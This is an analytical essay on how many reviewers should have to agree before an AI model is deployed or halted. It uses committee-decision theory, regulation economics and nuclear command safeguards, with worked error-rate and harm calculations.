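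A firm can also deliberately make stopping more expensive. American and European regulators let Facebook buy WhatsApp in 2014, and six years later the US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook over its acquisitions. In October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down at the same time. Ottaviani and Wickelgren read the outage as a sign that Facebook had begun to integrate the services, which would make breaking them up more expensive. They conclude that the possibility of this kind of manipulation weakens the case for relying on later review. An AI developer could do something similar by building its model into customers' systems. If reviewers then required more votes for a halt because so many people relied on the model, they would be rewarding the developer for making it harder to stop. It would be better to estimate this reliance before release and consider it in the deployment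 decision.

Keeping the halting threshold low also carries a risk. Ottaviani and Wickelgren found that a firm may not propose an activity, even one that would be beneficial on average, if it expects the regulator to reverse it. In some of these cases, the regulator does better by promising to be lenient or not to review the activity again. This argument applies to projects that would lose heavily from an early halt, and is much weaker if the danger is so large that nobody should want the regulator to keep its promise.

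Even if stopping is free, the two thresholds can differ because use provides information. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, modelled a planner who tests a product, decides whether to release it, and keeps learning about it once it is on the market. The confidence level at which the planner withdraws the product is never higher than the level at which the planner releases it. Between the two levels, the planner would not release the product yet but would leave it on sale if it were already there. Before release, the planner can run more tests without harming anyone. After release, use provides evidence at no direct cost, and withdrawal is final, so it gives up the chance to find out that the product was good after all.

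In that model, a bad product does harm at a steady rate, so the planner can stop it after only a small part of the harm has occurred. If a dangerous AI model could do most of its harm in a single event, waiting for more evidence would be worth much less. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI model that a project can switch off for a day and then restart, because halting it doesn't permanently end the learning.

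A model's earlier approval is evidence that it is safe. Suppose half of all proposed models are dangerous. A rule of four approvals out of five passes 74% of the safe ones and 0.7% of the dangerous ones, so only about one released model in 110 is dangerous. Suppose the five reviewers then examine new evidence after release, with the same error rates as before. Halting on two votes, which matches the release rule, stops about 29 safe models for every dangerous one it catches. If a dangerous model did 30 times as much harm as a safe one does good, the harm these halts prevented would barely exceed the good they lost. Halting on three votes is better with these numbers, because it would stop only about 7 safe models for every dangerous one it catches, although it would miss 6% of the dangerous ones instead of 0.7%.

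That calculation holds only if the evidence is new. If reviewers reread the same test results, they will mostly repeat their first votes, and the matching rule of two still applies. The earlier approval also loses its weight if the model has since changed or people have found dangerous uses that nobody tested for.

Evidence from use may also be better than evidence from tests, which would make each alarm more reliable. If reviewers raised a false alarm about 1% of safe models while still recognising 80% of dangerous ones, a rule letting any one of five reviewers halt a model would stop 5% of safe models instead of 67%.

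When the project cannot recall every copy of a model, for example because anyone could download it, deploying it is more like a decision that cannot be halted, so it should take more approvals. This does not necessarily change the halting threshold. If half of all use is on copies the project cannot reach, halting the rest prevents half of the harm but also loses only half of the benefit, so the stakes ratio stays the same. But if people who intend harm are more likely to keep their own copies while ordinary users depend on the project's service, a halt would cut off most of the benefit and little of the harm, so it should take more votes.

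Most of these changes raise the number of votes needed for a halt, which may be why requiring broad agreement to halt seems natural. But a project can check the facts each change depends on. If it deploys on four approvals and halts on four votes, it is two votes away from the matching rule, and it should know which of these changes justifies the difference.

### Permission that stands and permission that lapses

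A *standing* permission lasts until enough reviewers withdraw it, while a *lapsing* permission ends on a set date unless enough reviewers renew it. If everyone votes, halting on two votes out of five is the same rule as renewing only on four votes out of five, by the equivalence above.

Real reviewers go on holiday, change jobs and leave requests unanswered. A missing vote favours the default, which is to keep the model running under a standing permission and to halt it under a lapsing one. The table uses the same five reviewers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of not voting.

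| | Standing: halt on two votes | Lapsing: renew on four votes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models left running, everyone votes | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Dangerous models left running, one vote in ten missing | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Safe models stopped, everyone votes | 26% | 26% |
| Safe models stopped, one vote in ten missing | 22% | 43% |

Missing votes more than triple the number of missed halts under the standing permission. Under the lapsing permission, they reduce missed halts but stop many more safe models. If the whole panel disappeared, a standing permission would continue indefinitely, while a lapsing one would end on its expiry date.

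A permission that lapses unless renewed suits a model when failing to halt it would be far worse than halting it needlessly. A project can reduce needless halts by reminding absent reviewers to vote before the renewal date. Each renewal is still another chance to stop a safe model by mistake, so shorter permission periods make such mistakes more likely. The permission also stays in force if a danger appears the day after a renewal, so a project that wants protection between renewals needs a halting rule as well.

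Nuclear reactors use a version of the lapsing rule that applies continuously instead of on a set date. The protection system described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* has two trip channels, and it shuts the reactor down within seconds if at least one sensor in each channel detects a problem. A broken sensor counts as an alarm. Because shutdown requires an alarm in both channels, a single broken sensor can't stop the reactor, but operators repair it urgently because, until they do, one alarm in the other channel would cause a shutdown. The reactor therefore runs only while at least one channel is free of alarms and faults.

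The default also affects who looks for evidence. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can use some of its resources to investigate whether its product is harmful, which lowers its chance of developing the product successfully. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If it finds proof of harm, it can ban the product or allow it and impose a fine. If its investigation is inconclusive, it must leave the product on sale or attempt a ban that politics or the courts may defeat.

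If an unproven product stays on sale, the firm has no reason to investigate, because evidence of harm can only bring it a fine. If the regulator would ban the product without proof, the firm may investigate to show that the harm is tolerable, as long as it would still profit after the fine. Figueroa and colleagues found that the rules which give the best decisions after release remove the firm's reason to investigate before it. To restore that reason, the regulator may need the power to ban without proof even when the expected harm is small, which will sometimes take good products off the market.

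They name AI among the technologies they have in mind, but their analysis focuses on products that makers cannot easily modify, such as asbestos or lead paint. An AI developer can often retrain a model or restrict what it does, so reviewers have more options than a ban or a fine. The point about incentives applies to AI more easily. A developer who needs its permission renewed has to supply evidence that reviewers will accept, while one whose permission doesn't expire can wait for somebody else to find the problem.

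### "Always" and "never" in nuclear weapons control

The armed forces of nuclear states have spent decades guarding against two opposite errors in one system. The political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) calls this the always/never dilemma in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, his testimony to the US Senate's foreign relations committee. The weapons must always be usable on a valid order, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy might hope to disable them by striking first, but they must never go off by accident or without authority.

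For weapons, the default is that none goes off. An accidental or unauthorised detonation is an error of commission, and a failure to carry out a valid order is an error of omission. Different arrangements guard against each error.

The safeguards for "never" work in series, as in a hierarchy, so a weapon works only if it passes every check that applies to it. Feaver listed sensing devices that block detonation unless the warhead goes through the exact sequence of spin, altitude change and other physical effects of an intended use. Launch crews must authenticate the order. In the later Cold War, weapons stationed near possible battlefields also had permissive action links, locks that make a weapon inert without the right code.

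The safeguards for "always" work in parallel, as in a polyarchy, so one working route is enough. According to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's command centre normally sends out launch orders. If an attack destroys it, an airborne command post can take over, and one such aircraft is always ready to take off within minutes. Another type of aircraft backs up the strategic forces' own headquarters. It can relay the president's order and launch land-based missiles itself if their control centres are out of action.

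The system therefore uses different thresholds for different steps. An order can travel by any of several routes, but it must pass every lock at the end. If three independent routes each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together once in a thousand attempts. If three independent locks would each let a false order through 10% of the time, a false order gets past all three once in a thousand attempts. Both errors are rarer than they would be with one route and one lock.

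But the two goals still conflict. If each lock wrongly refuses a valid order 1% of the time, three in a row refuse about 3%, and every extra route for sending orders is another way in for a false one. Feaver warned that measures serving one goal can compromise the other. His example was giving lower commanders advance authority to launch, which makes it harder for an enemy to disable the arsenal but easier for someone to use a weapon without authority or in confusion. Giles David Arceneaux, of the University of Colorado, argued that states endanger the stability between them when they give lower-level commanders the ability to launch early in a crisis.

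None of these locks tests whether the order is wise. Knight-Boyle explains that the US president alone decides, need not consult anybody and can give the order even if every adviser objects. The decision to launch therefore has only one reviewer. A mistaken but valid order would pass every safeguard for "never", and the communications built for "always" would help it get through.

The warning system checks the president's information by comparing two sources that rely on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars track the missile in flight. However, the radars could identify a long-range missile only about ten minutes after launch. Nothing obliges the president to wait for them, so they provide a check only if there is time to use them.

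The president's decision whether to launch can also go wrong in two ways. In a proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), the retired admiral James Winnefeld described two possible disasters: an attack is real but the president does not launch because of uncertainty, or there is no attack and the president launches missiles that nobody can recall. He argued that time pressure makes both more likely, as does the belief that the only choices are to launch at once or do nothing. He proposed another option, "decide under attack". One reform that outside experts had proposed to Congress, requiring a second official to certify the order, would reduce mistaken launches but could block a justified one. Feaver preferred reforms that give the president and advisers more time, because a better-considered decision can reduce both errors.

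A switch for halting an AI model has an always/never problem too. It must work whenever an authorised person uses it, and an outsider or a software fault must not be able to set it off. The same design suits it, with several people having separate routes to the switch and each having to prove who they are. How many of them should agree before anyone uses it is a separate question. Even a perfectly reliable switch is no help if the rule requires five votes and only four arrive.

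The right balance depends on how easily a mistake can be undone. Nobody can take back a nuclear launch, but a project can usually restart a model that it halted by mistake, so a halting switch can lean further towards "always". Releasing a model that anyone can download is closer to a launch because it is hard to reverse, so it calls for more checks in series.

Feaver also described a "paradox of control". When commanders restrict their subordinates so tightly that they can't do their jobs, the subordinates find ways around the rules, and the commanders may not know. Similarly, a halting rule that keeps stopping safe models could lead the staff who depend on them to route work through a copy that the switch doesn't reach. The project would then formally have a low halting threshold, but nobody could stop the model.

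## How many reviewers must agree

A project has to choose its deployment rule before it can choose a halting rule to match. In their 1988 article on committees, Sah and Stiglitz worked out the best number of approvals, k, to require from a panel of n reviewers who vote separately and have the same p1 and p2.

If each reviewer approves with probability p, exactly j of the n approve with probability C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. For example, any one of five reviewers could be the only dissenter, so C(5, 4) is 5, and a proposal that each approves 80% of the time gets exactly four approvals with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%. The panel accepts on k approvals or more, so its acceptance probability adds up these terms:

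h(k, n, p) = Σ C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j), from j = k to j = n.

Let h1 be this probability for a good proposal and h2 for a bad one. The panel earns α·z1·h1 − (1 − α)·z2·h2 per proposal on average. Dividing by α·z1, which is what a perfect panel would earn, gives h1 − β·h2, where β = (1 − α)z2 / (α·z1) is the stakes ratio. The best k maximises h1 − β·h2.

### Weighing a split vote

If a panel lowers its threshold from four approvals to three, the only change is that it also accepts proposals with exactly three approvals. The change is worthwhile if those extra proposals make money as a group. The same reasoning settled the choice between two reviewers in series and two in parallel, where the outcomes differ only for proposals on which the two reviewers disagree.

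A good proposal gets exactly j approvals with probability C(n, j)·p1^j·(1 − p1)^(n − j), and a bad one with the same expression in p2. The C(n, j) cancels, so proposals with j approvals make money as a group if

(p1/p2)^j × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p2))^(n − j) > β.

The left side measures the *evidence* in the votes. Each approval multiplies it by p1/p2, which is above 1, and each rejection multiplies it by (1 − p1)/(1 − p2), which is below 1. Exchanging a rejection for an approval always strengthens the evidence, so if three approvals are enough, four are too. The best k is therefore the smallest number of approvals at which the evidence reaches β. (If the two are exactly equal, accepting and rejecting are worth the same.)

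If the evidence exceeds β even when everyone votes no, the organisation should accept everything without review. If the evidence falls short of β even when everyone votes yes, it should reject everything. Sah and Stiglitz excluded the second case by assuming that some voting rule makes a profit. That is reasonable for a firm choosing investments, since it would otherwise close, but the assumption may not hold for a project that might release a dangerous AI model.

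### When a majority is right

If a reviewer is as likely to reject a good proposal as to approve a bad one, then p2 = 1 − p1, and a rejection cancels an approval. If β is also 1, the panel should accept any proposal with more approvals than rejections, which is majority rule.

Majority rule can fail if either condition is not met. The strict reviewers from the comparison of series and parallel approve half of the good proposals and a tenth of the bad ones. Each of their approvals multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by 5, while each rejection divides them by only 1.8. With a β of 1, two approvals from a panel of five strict reviewers are enough. A panel of five lenient reviewers, who approve 90% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones, should require four.

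Sah and Stiglitz proved that the best k is above a majority if β is above 1 and reviewers approve bad proposals more often than they reject good ones, and below a majority if both conditions are reversed. If only one is reversed, the best k has to be calculated. For example, with a β of 10, the best k for five strict reviewers goes back to three.

Worse projects call for a larger k because a given set of votes provides the same evidence as before but must outweigh a larger β. Sah and Stiglitz also found that, when the two errors are equally likely, more accurate reviewers move the best rule closer to a majority, whether it started above or below one, because a smaller lead in votes then provides as much evidence.

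### Five reviewers and a dangerous model

Suppose again that five reviewers each approve 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 4 and each rejection divides them by 4, so j approvals and 5 − j rejections multiply the odds by 4^(2j − 5).

| Approvals out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the model is safe | 1/1,024 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |

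If 5% of candidate models are dangerous, and releasing one loses 200 times what releasing a safe one gains, β is 0.05 × 200 / 0.95, or about 10.5. Three approvals are too few to justify a release and four are enough, so the project should require four.

The same result is easier to see as odds. Before anyone votes, the odds that a model is safe are 19 to 1. Three approvals and two rejections raise them to 76 to 1, which is too low if deploying an unsafe model does 200 times as much harm as deploying a safe one does good. Four approvals and one rejection raise them to 1,216 to 1, which is high enough.

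If a dangerous release lost 2,000 times the gain, β would be about 105 and the project would need all five approvals. If it lost 20,000 times the gain, β would be about 1,053, slightly more than the 1,024 that five approvals provide, so the project shouldn't deploy any model based on these reviewers' approval alone, even when all five agree that it is safe.

The next table shows what each rule earns on average from 100 candidate models, counting the gain from one safe model as 1. A perfect panel would earn 95. The last column shows a hierarchy of three, the best pure chain when the loss is 200 times the gain.

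| Loss from a dangerous model | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 | Chain of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 31.6 | 63.3 | 30.8 | 40.6 |
| 2,000 | −490 | 2.8 | 27.9 | −31.4 |
| 20,000 | −5,703 | −602 | −0.9 | −751 |

In the top row, a simple majority and unanimity earn almost the same. A majority releases nearly all the safe models but loses 58 on dangerous ones, while unanimity loses only 0.3 on dangerous models but releases fewer than a third of the safe ones. Someone who looked only at dangerous releases would choose unanimity, which earns half as much as requiring four approvals.

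In the bottom row, a model with five approvals is still probably safe, at odds of 19,456 to 1, but the project needs stronger evidence to release it. With eight equally accurate reviewers, it could release on seven approvals and earn 39. Better reviewers would also help. If each of the five erred 10% of the time instead of 20%, five approvals would provide evidence of 59,049.

The project doesn't need a precise estimate of the harm, because replacing one of the five reviewers' rejections with an approval multiplies the evidence by 16. Requiring four approvals is best for any loss between 76 and 1,216 times the gain. The project needs a more careful estimate of the reviewers' accuracy, because errors in that estimate compound over five votes. If each reviewer erred 30% of the time, the evidence from five approvals would be only 69 instead of 1,024, and a project facing the 2,000-fold loss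 should release nothing. The evidence would also be much weaker than 1,024 if the reviewers tended to make the same mistakes.

If nothing else has changed since release, β for halting is the reciprocal of β for deployment. At the 200-fold loss, it is about 0.095 and two votes to halt are enough, as the matching rule requires when deployment takes four. At a 2,000-fold loss, one vote is enough. At a 20,000-fold loss, the project should halt the model even if nobody votes to, because it should never have released it.

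### A lead in votes, not a share of them

The evidence in the example depends only on how far approvals outnumber rejections, which is 2j − 5 when j of the five reviewers approve. With a β of 10.5, approvals must lead by at least two votes, which means three on an odd-sized panel because the lead there is always odd. The required lead doesn't grow with the panel, so the required share of votes shrinks as the panel gets larger.

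| Panel size | Approvals needed when β is 10.5 | Share of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 25 | 14 | 56% |
| 101 | 52 | 51% |

Organisations often write their approval rules as shares, which is a mistake if the panel grows. Suppose a project treats "four out of five" as "80%" and enlarges its panel to 25. It would then require 20 approvals and reject 38% of safe models, while requiring 14 would reject only about 0.15%. Dangerous models would hardly ever get through under either rule.

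The table follows what Sah and Stiglitz called the marginal majority rule, which requires one more approval whenever the panel grows by two. The rule holds whatever β is, provided the two errors are equally likely. When they aren't, the best k still rises more slowly than the panel, but at a different rate. The economist Winston Koh gives a formula for this rate in *The Optimal Design of Fallible Organizations* (2004). Under his formula, each extra strict reviewer from the earlier example adds about 0.27 to the best k, and each extra lenient one adds about 0.73. A large panel of strict reviewers should therefore accept a proposal if just over a quarter of them approve it.

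All of this assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. If a hundred reviewers have all read the same report, their votes aren't a hundred independent pieces of evidence, and a narrow lead for one side may mean very little.

### The best chain

A hierarchy has no k to choose, only a length, and the best chain maximises p1ⁿ − β·p2ⁿ. Treating n as a continuous quantity and setting the derivative to zero gives

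(p1/p2)ⁿ = β·ln p2 / ln p1, and so n = ln(β·ln p2 / ln p1) / ln(p1/p2).

This is Sah and Stiglitz's formula when reviewing costs nothing. If reviewing is costly, they replace β with a smaller number, which shortens the chain.

In the example with the 200-fold loss, the formula gives a best chain length of 3.1. A chain of two earns 20.8, a chain of three 40.6, a chain of four 37.3 and a chain of five 30.8. The chain of three is the best, but a 4-of-5 committee earns 63.3. The committee makes fewer errors of both kinds than the chain of three, releasing 74% of safe models instead of 51% and 0.7% of dangerous ones instead of 0.8%.

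The committee uses two more people, but they help only because its rule allows release despite one dissent. Adding a fourth reviewer to the chain, where everyone must approve, lowers earnings from 40.6 to 37.3. If the four instead form a committee that releases on three approvals, earnings rise to 50.6.

### Lowering both errors at once

Lengthening a chain always rejects more good projects, and enlarging a polyarchy always approves more bad ones. A committee can reduce both errors by adding members and adjusting k, the number of approvals required. If each reviewer misjudges 20% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, a majority vote among three reviewers is wrong 10.4% of the time, among five 5.8% and among nine 2.0%. Sah and Stiglitz note that the errors shrink towards zero as the panel grows, as long as the required share k/n stays between p2 and p1. By the law of large numbers, the share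 of reviewers who approve approaches p1 for a good project and p2 for a bad one, so a threshold between them eventually separates the two.

Hierarchies and polyarchies can also be nested. Suppose four reviewers work in two pairs, and a project goes ahead if both members of either pair approve it. Each pair is a hierarchy, and the two pairs together form a polyarchy. A pair approves with probability p², so the whole structure approves with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². If each reviewer approves good projects with probability p1 = 0.8 and bad ones with probability p2 = 0.2, the structure accepts 87% of good projects and 7.8% of bad ones, which is better than a single reviewer on both counts. The reverse arrangement, a hierarchy of polyarchies, requires at least one approval from each pair and accepts 92% of good projects and 13% of bad ones.

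Structures that combine hierarchy and polyarchy are common. Sah and Stiglitz remark that an economy of many firms is roughly a polyarchy of hierarchies, since each firm is a chain of approvals and an idea needs only one firm to accept it.

Plotting the organisation's chance of approving a project against a single reviewer's chance, p, shows why nesting works. A hierarchy's curve, pⁿ, lies below the diagonal everywhere, so it is stricter than its members about every project, while a polyarchy's curve lies above the diagonal everywhere. To lower both errors, the curve has to cross the diagonal, lying below it at p2 and above it at p1. Ioannides (2003), in *Complexity and Organizational Architecture*, found that an organisation improves on its members only if its curve is S-shaped, and that polyarchies of hierarchies and hierarchies of polyarchies both have such curves.

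The mathematics comes from a theorem that Moore and Shannon (1956) proved in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*. A relay is a switch that can fail by staying open when it should close or by closing when it should stay open, just as a reviewer can err by omission or commission. Drăgoi and Beiu (2019) explain in *Fast Reliability Ranking of Matchstick Minimal Networks* that Moore and Shannon's method was to replace every relay in a circuit with a copy of the whole circuit, and then repeat this. Each round makes the S-curve steeper, and in the limit it becomes a step that blocks everything below a certain p and passes everything above it.

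Two pairs of reviewers approve good projects with probability 0.87 and bad ones with probability 0.078. Substituting each probability for p in 1 − (1 − p²)² gives the figures for 16 reviewers, and repeating the substitution gives the figures for 64.

| Reviewers | Good projects rejected | Bad projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 13% | 7.8% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 0.03% |

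The method works only if the curve crosses the diagonal between p2 and p1. This one crosses at a p of about 0.62. Strict reviewers have a p1 of 0.5, which is below the crossing point, so each round of nesting makes them reject more good projects, and the share they approve falls from 50% to 44% and then 35%. The curve for the hierarchy of polyarchies crosses at about 0.38, which is between the strict reviewers' p2 of 0.1 and their p1. Its first round raises the share of good projects they approve to 56% and cuts the share of bad projects they accept from 10% to 3.6%. The right order of nesting therefore depends on the reviewers. Drăgoi and Beiu proved that, among circuits built by nesting pairs of switches in this way from a given number of switches, none is best at both passing what it should pass and blocking what it should block over the whole range of p.

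### Nesting against counting

Nested structures need many reviewers to be accurate. Sixty-four reviewers in the structure above reject 1.3% of good projects, while eleven reviewers deciding by simple majority reject 1.2%. The eleven also accept 1.2% of bad projects, compared with 0.03% for the nested structure, but adding a few reviewers would reduce both of their error rates.

Sah and Stiglitz made a similar point about the Moore–Shannon theorem, observing that with unlimited reviewers many simpler arrangements would do as well. But they also suggested that a complicated committee, such as one split into two subcommittees that must both approve, could generally do better than a simple one of the same size. They were puzzled that real organisations are so often simple.

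The puzzle mostly disappears in their own model. If all reviewers are equally good and make independent mistakes, the evidence depends only on how many approve. The best k-of-n rule accepts every combination of votes whose evidence exceeds β and rejects every one whose evidence falls short, so no other way of combining the same votes can beat it.

A nested committee can make more mistakes than a simple majority of the same reviewers. Suppose nine reviewers sit in three subcommittees of three, and a project passes if at least two subcommittees each have a majority for it. *Complexity and Organizational Architecture* (Ioannides, 2011), a later version of the same paper, shows that a committee improves when each member is replaced by a copy of the whole committee. In this example, errors fall from 10.4% with three reviewers to 3.0% with nine, but a simple majority of the nine errs only 2.0%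 of the time. The nested committee can pass a project that five of the nine reject, if the four approvals are split evenly between two subcommittees, and it can reject one that five approve.

Nesting has other advantages not reflected in the count. A chain or a pair can stop early, so it may need fewer reviews, and nobody has to collect all the votes. *Design of Decision-Making Organizations* gives general proofs of how to build the most reliable structure between the two extremes.

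Structure also matters when reviewers differ in ability. Each approval or rejection multiplies the evidence by a different amount, according to that reviewer's p1 and p2. Suppose one of the five reviewers is an expert who errs only 5% of the time, while the others still err 20% of the time. An approval from the expert multiplies the evidence by 19, and one from any other reviewer multiplies it by 4. With a β of 10.5, the project should release a model if the expert and at least two others approve, or if all four others approve and the expert objects. A rule that counts all five votes equally cannot reproduce this. *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 1997) derives the best rule for committees of a fixed size in a general framework that includes several earlier results as special cases.

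### When a pure hierarchy or polyarchy is best

In *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, Ruth Ben-Yashar and Shmuel Nitzan argued against the two pure forms because an organisation's size can change very little before its best rule stops being a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy.

In the running example, unanimity is the best rule for a panel of n only if β lies between 4^(n − 2) and 4ⁿ. Below that range, the panel should approve even with one dissenter, and above it, even unanimous approval isn't enough to justify going ahead. For any given β, unanimity is best for only two panel sizes, such as two and three when β is 10.5, or four and five when it is 105.

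Pure hierarchy and polyarchy are still not the best rules when each review costs money. *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Koh, 2005) models an organisation that pays for every review and can stop at any point. Reviewers have fixed accuracy and vote one after another. Under the best policy, the organisation accepts if the number of approvals reaches an upper threshold, rejects if it is at or below a lower one, and otherwise pays for another review. Both thresholds move as the votes come in, and the gap between them narrows as the organisation approaches the maximum number of reviews.

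Koh found that a pure hierarchy is best only at the smallest size at which unanimous approval justifies going ahead. That size is ln β / ln(p1/p2), which is 1.7 in the example and so rounds up to two reviewers. A smaller hierarchy is worse than rejecting everything, and a larger one is worse than a more flexible rule, though in the example unanimity is still right for three reviewers because reviewers come in whole numbers. The same holds for a polyarchy when β is below 1, except that a polyarchy that is too small is worse than accepting everything.

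Koh's 2004 paper reaches the opposite conclusion, that a hierarchy and a polyarchy are the only possible best forms when adding reviewers costs something. The difference is that reviewers there choose how strict to be. Each sees a signal of the project's quality and approves if it exceeds a standard, and the organisation chooses the standard, k and n together. Koh finds that the best standard depends only on the reviewers' expertise. He then argues that panels of different sizes earn the same before costs if each uses its best k, so the cheapest workable panel wins. That panel is a hierarchy if β is above 1 and a polyarchy if it is below 1. (Koh's own β is the inverse of the one here, so his text has these the other way round.)

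The claim that panels of different sizes earn the same is wrong. Suppose β is 1, the signals follow bell curves, and a reviewer using the best standard errs 20% of the time in each direction. One reviewer captures 60% of the gain from perfect decisions, a majority of three captures 79%, and a majority of five captures 88%. All three panels satisfy Koh's conditions, which test whether changing k alone or n alone would help. A panel can pass both tests even though raising k and n together would help a great deal.

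Including reviewers' costs doesn't restore the result either. If each reviewer costs 7% of the perfect gain, a majority of three keeps 58% of that gain after costs, more than a panel of any other size. The best hierarchy or polyarchy of two keeps 55%, even with its reviewers' standards adjusted to suit the structure. These figures barely change if β is slightly above or below 1, the cases the theorem covers.

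A weaker version of Koh's conclusion still holds. Costs favour small panels, and in a small panel the best rule is often a pure one. With two reviewers, the only options are to require one approval or both, and each is a pure rule.

Pure hierarchies cope badly with a change in their own size, although Sah and Stiglitz guessed that simple organisations might be common because they cope well when circumstances change. If a project that faces the 200-fold loss starts with three reviewers who must all approve, and later adds three more who must also approve, its earnings per 100 models fall from 40.6 to 24.8. If it instead released a model on four approvals out of six, earnings would rise to 68.6.

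## Cost, delay and repeated decisions

Every member of a committee judges every proposal, while a chain stops at the first rejection and a polyarchy at the first approval. For most decisions the order of review affects only the cost and the waiting time. When the decision is whether to halt a model that is already doing harm, the order also affects how much harm the model does before the decision is made.

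### Counting the reviews

If each reviewer approves with probability p, the first reviewer in a chain judges every proposal, the second judges only a share p of them, and the third only p². The average number of reviews in a chain of n is therefore

1 + p + p² + … + p^(n − 1) = (1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p).

In a polyarchy, a proposal goes to the next reviewer only if the previous one rejects it, so 1 − p replaces p, and the average number of reviews is [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p.

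A committee can save reviews too, if it polls its members one at a time and stops once the remaining votes can't change the result. Under a 4-of-5 rule, it can stop after four approvals or two rejections. The table gives the average number of reviews for five reviewers who each approve 80% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones.

| Arrangement | Reviews per safe model | Reviews per dangerous model |
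|---|---|---|
| Committee, everyone votes | 5 | 5 |
| Chain of five | 3.4 | 1.25 |
| 4-of-5, stopping early | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 3-of-5, stopping early | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Polyarchy of five | 1.25 | 3.4 |

A chain drops bad proposals quickly, and a polyarchy accepts good ones quickly. However many members a polyarchy has, it needs at most α/p1 + (1 − α)/p2 reviews per proposal on average, which is about 3.1 here if half the models are safe.

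In their 1988 article, Sah and Stiglitz proved that when reviews cost more, the best chain, polyarchy and committee all have fewer reviewers, though the effect may be too small to remove a whole reviewer. The number of approvals the best committee should require also falls, but by less than its size. In the running example, 5% of candidate models are dangerous and releasing one loses 200 times what a safe one gains. The best chain has three reviewers until a review costs 17% of the gain from a safe model, and above that no chain covers its costs.

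Higher review costs also favour chains and polyarchies over committees of the same size, and can do so when the sizes differ. In the running example, a 4-of-5 committee earns 63.3 per 100 models before paying for 500 reviews, and a chain of three earns 40.6 before paying for 238. The chain therefore does better once a review costs more than about 9% of the gain from a safe model. This comparison follows Sah and Stiglitz in assuming that a committee collects every vote. If the committee stops once the result is certain, it needs only 418 reviews, and the chain does better only when a review costs more than about 13% of the gain.

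### Stopping before the result is certain

A committee that stops voting once the result is settled makes the same decisions as one that collects every vote. Under Koh's sequential rule, a committee can stop sooner, because it seeks another review only if that review is worth its cost.

If the first three reviewers all approve a model in the running example, the odds that it is safe are already 1,216 to 1, and only two further rejections could block it under the 4-of-5 rule. Counting the gain from a safe model as 1, continuing the reviews would prevent an average loss of 0.105 from dangerous models but give up 0.04 from safe ones, and would take 1.2 more reviews on average. If a review costs more than about 5% of the gain from a safe model, the project should release the model after three straight approvals.

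Koh's evaluation costs include the reviewers' time, the delay to other projects waiting for their attention, and the risk that a competitor invests first. If these costs rise as the evaluation goes on, the best rule decides more cases early, and the organisation accepts more bad projects and rejects more good ones.

He also found a way to save time without wasting any reviews. Every decision needs some minimum number of votes, so the organisation can collect that many at the same time and then ask one reviewer at a time. Under the 4-of-5 rule, the fastest possible decision is a rejection after two votes, so the organisation can always ask the first two reviewers at once.

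### Waiting for a decision

Sah and Stiglitz ranked the three arrangements by delay, assuming that each accepted project loses value in proportion to the number of reviews done in sequence. A committee has the shortest delay because its members work at the same time. A hierarchy has the longest because every project it accepts must pass all n reviewers in turn. In a polyarchy of five, an accepted good project waits for about 1.25 reviews on average.

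The ranking assumes that committee members don't talk to each other. Sah and Stiglitz noted that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of members if everybody listens at once, and much faster if they talk in pairs. If each of five members needs ten minutes to explain a view, one meeting takes 50 minutes, while separate conversations take 200 minutes.

It also leaves out delay on rejected projects. That is reasonable for an investment, because nobody loses much by waiting to hear that a bad project has been rejected. For a halting decision, the "accepted project" is a shutdown, and a dangerous model keeps running during the delay.

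### Collecting signatures while harm continues

If a model does harm at a steady rate of r an hour, and the last vote needed to halt it arrives T hours after the alarm, the expected harm between the alarm and that vote is r times the average of T.

In an invented case, a running model does £100,000 of harm an hour and all five reviewers would vote to halt it. Each needs two hours on average to see the request, study the evidence and vote. Reply times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, so some replies arrive within minutes and others take most of a day. If the project asks the reviewers one at a time, each vote adds two hours on average. If it asks all five at once, the first reply takes 2/5 of an hour on average, because any of the five might send it. The next takes another 2/4 of an hour, then 2/3, 2/2 and 2/1.

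| Votes needed to halt | Asked one at a time | Harm | Asked all at once | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | £200,000 | 0.4 hours | £40,000 |
| 2 | 4 hours | £400,000 | 0.9 hours | £90,000 |
| 3 | 6 hours | £600,000 | 1.6 hours | £157,000 |
| 4 | 8 hours | £800,000 | 2.6 hours | £257,000 |
| 5 | 10 hours | £1,000,000 | 4.6 hours | £457,000 |

Asking all the reviewers at once cuts the harm by more than half in every row. The reduction is smallest when all five must agree, because the project then has to wait for the slowest reviewer.

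The table leaves out reviewers who study the evidence and get it wrong. If each reviewer recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time, a rule that needs four votes never halts 26% of dangerous models. If a missed model runs for another week before something else stops it, the misses add about £4.4 million to the average harm. That is far more than the delay adds, so reducing the number of votes required matters more here than collecting them faster.

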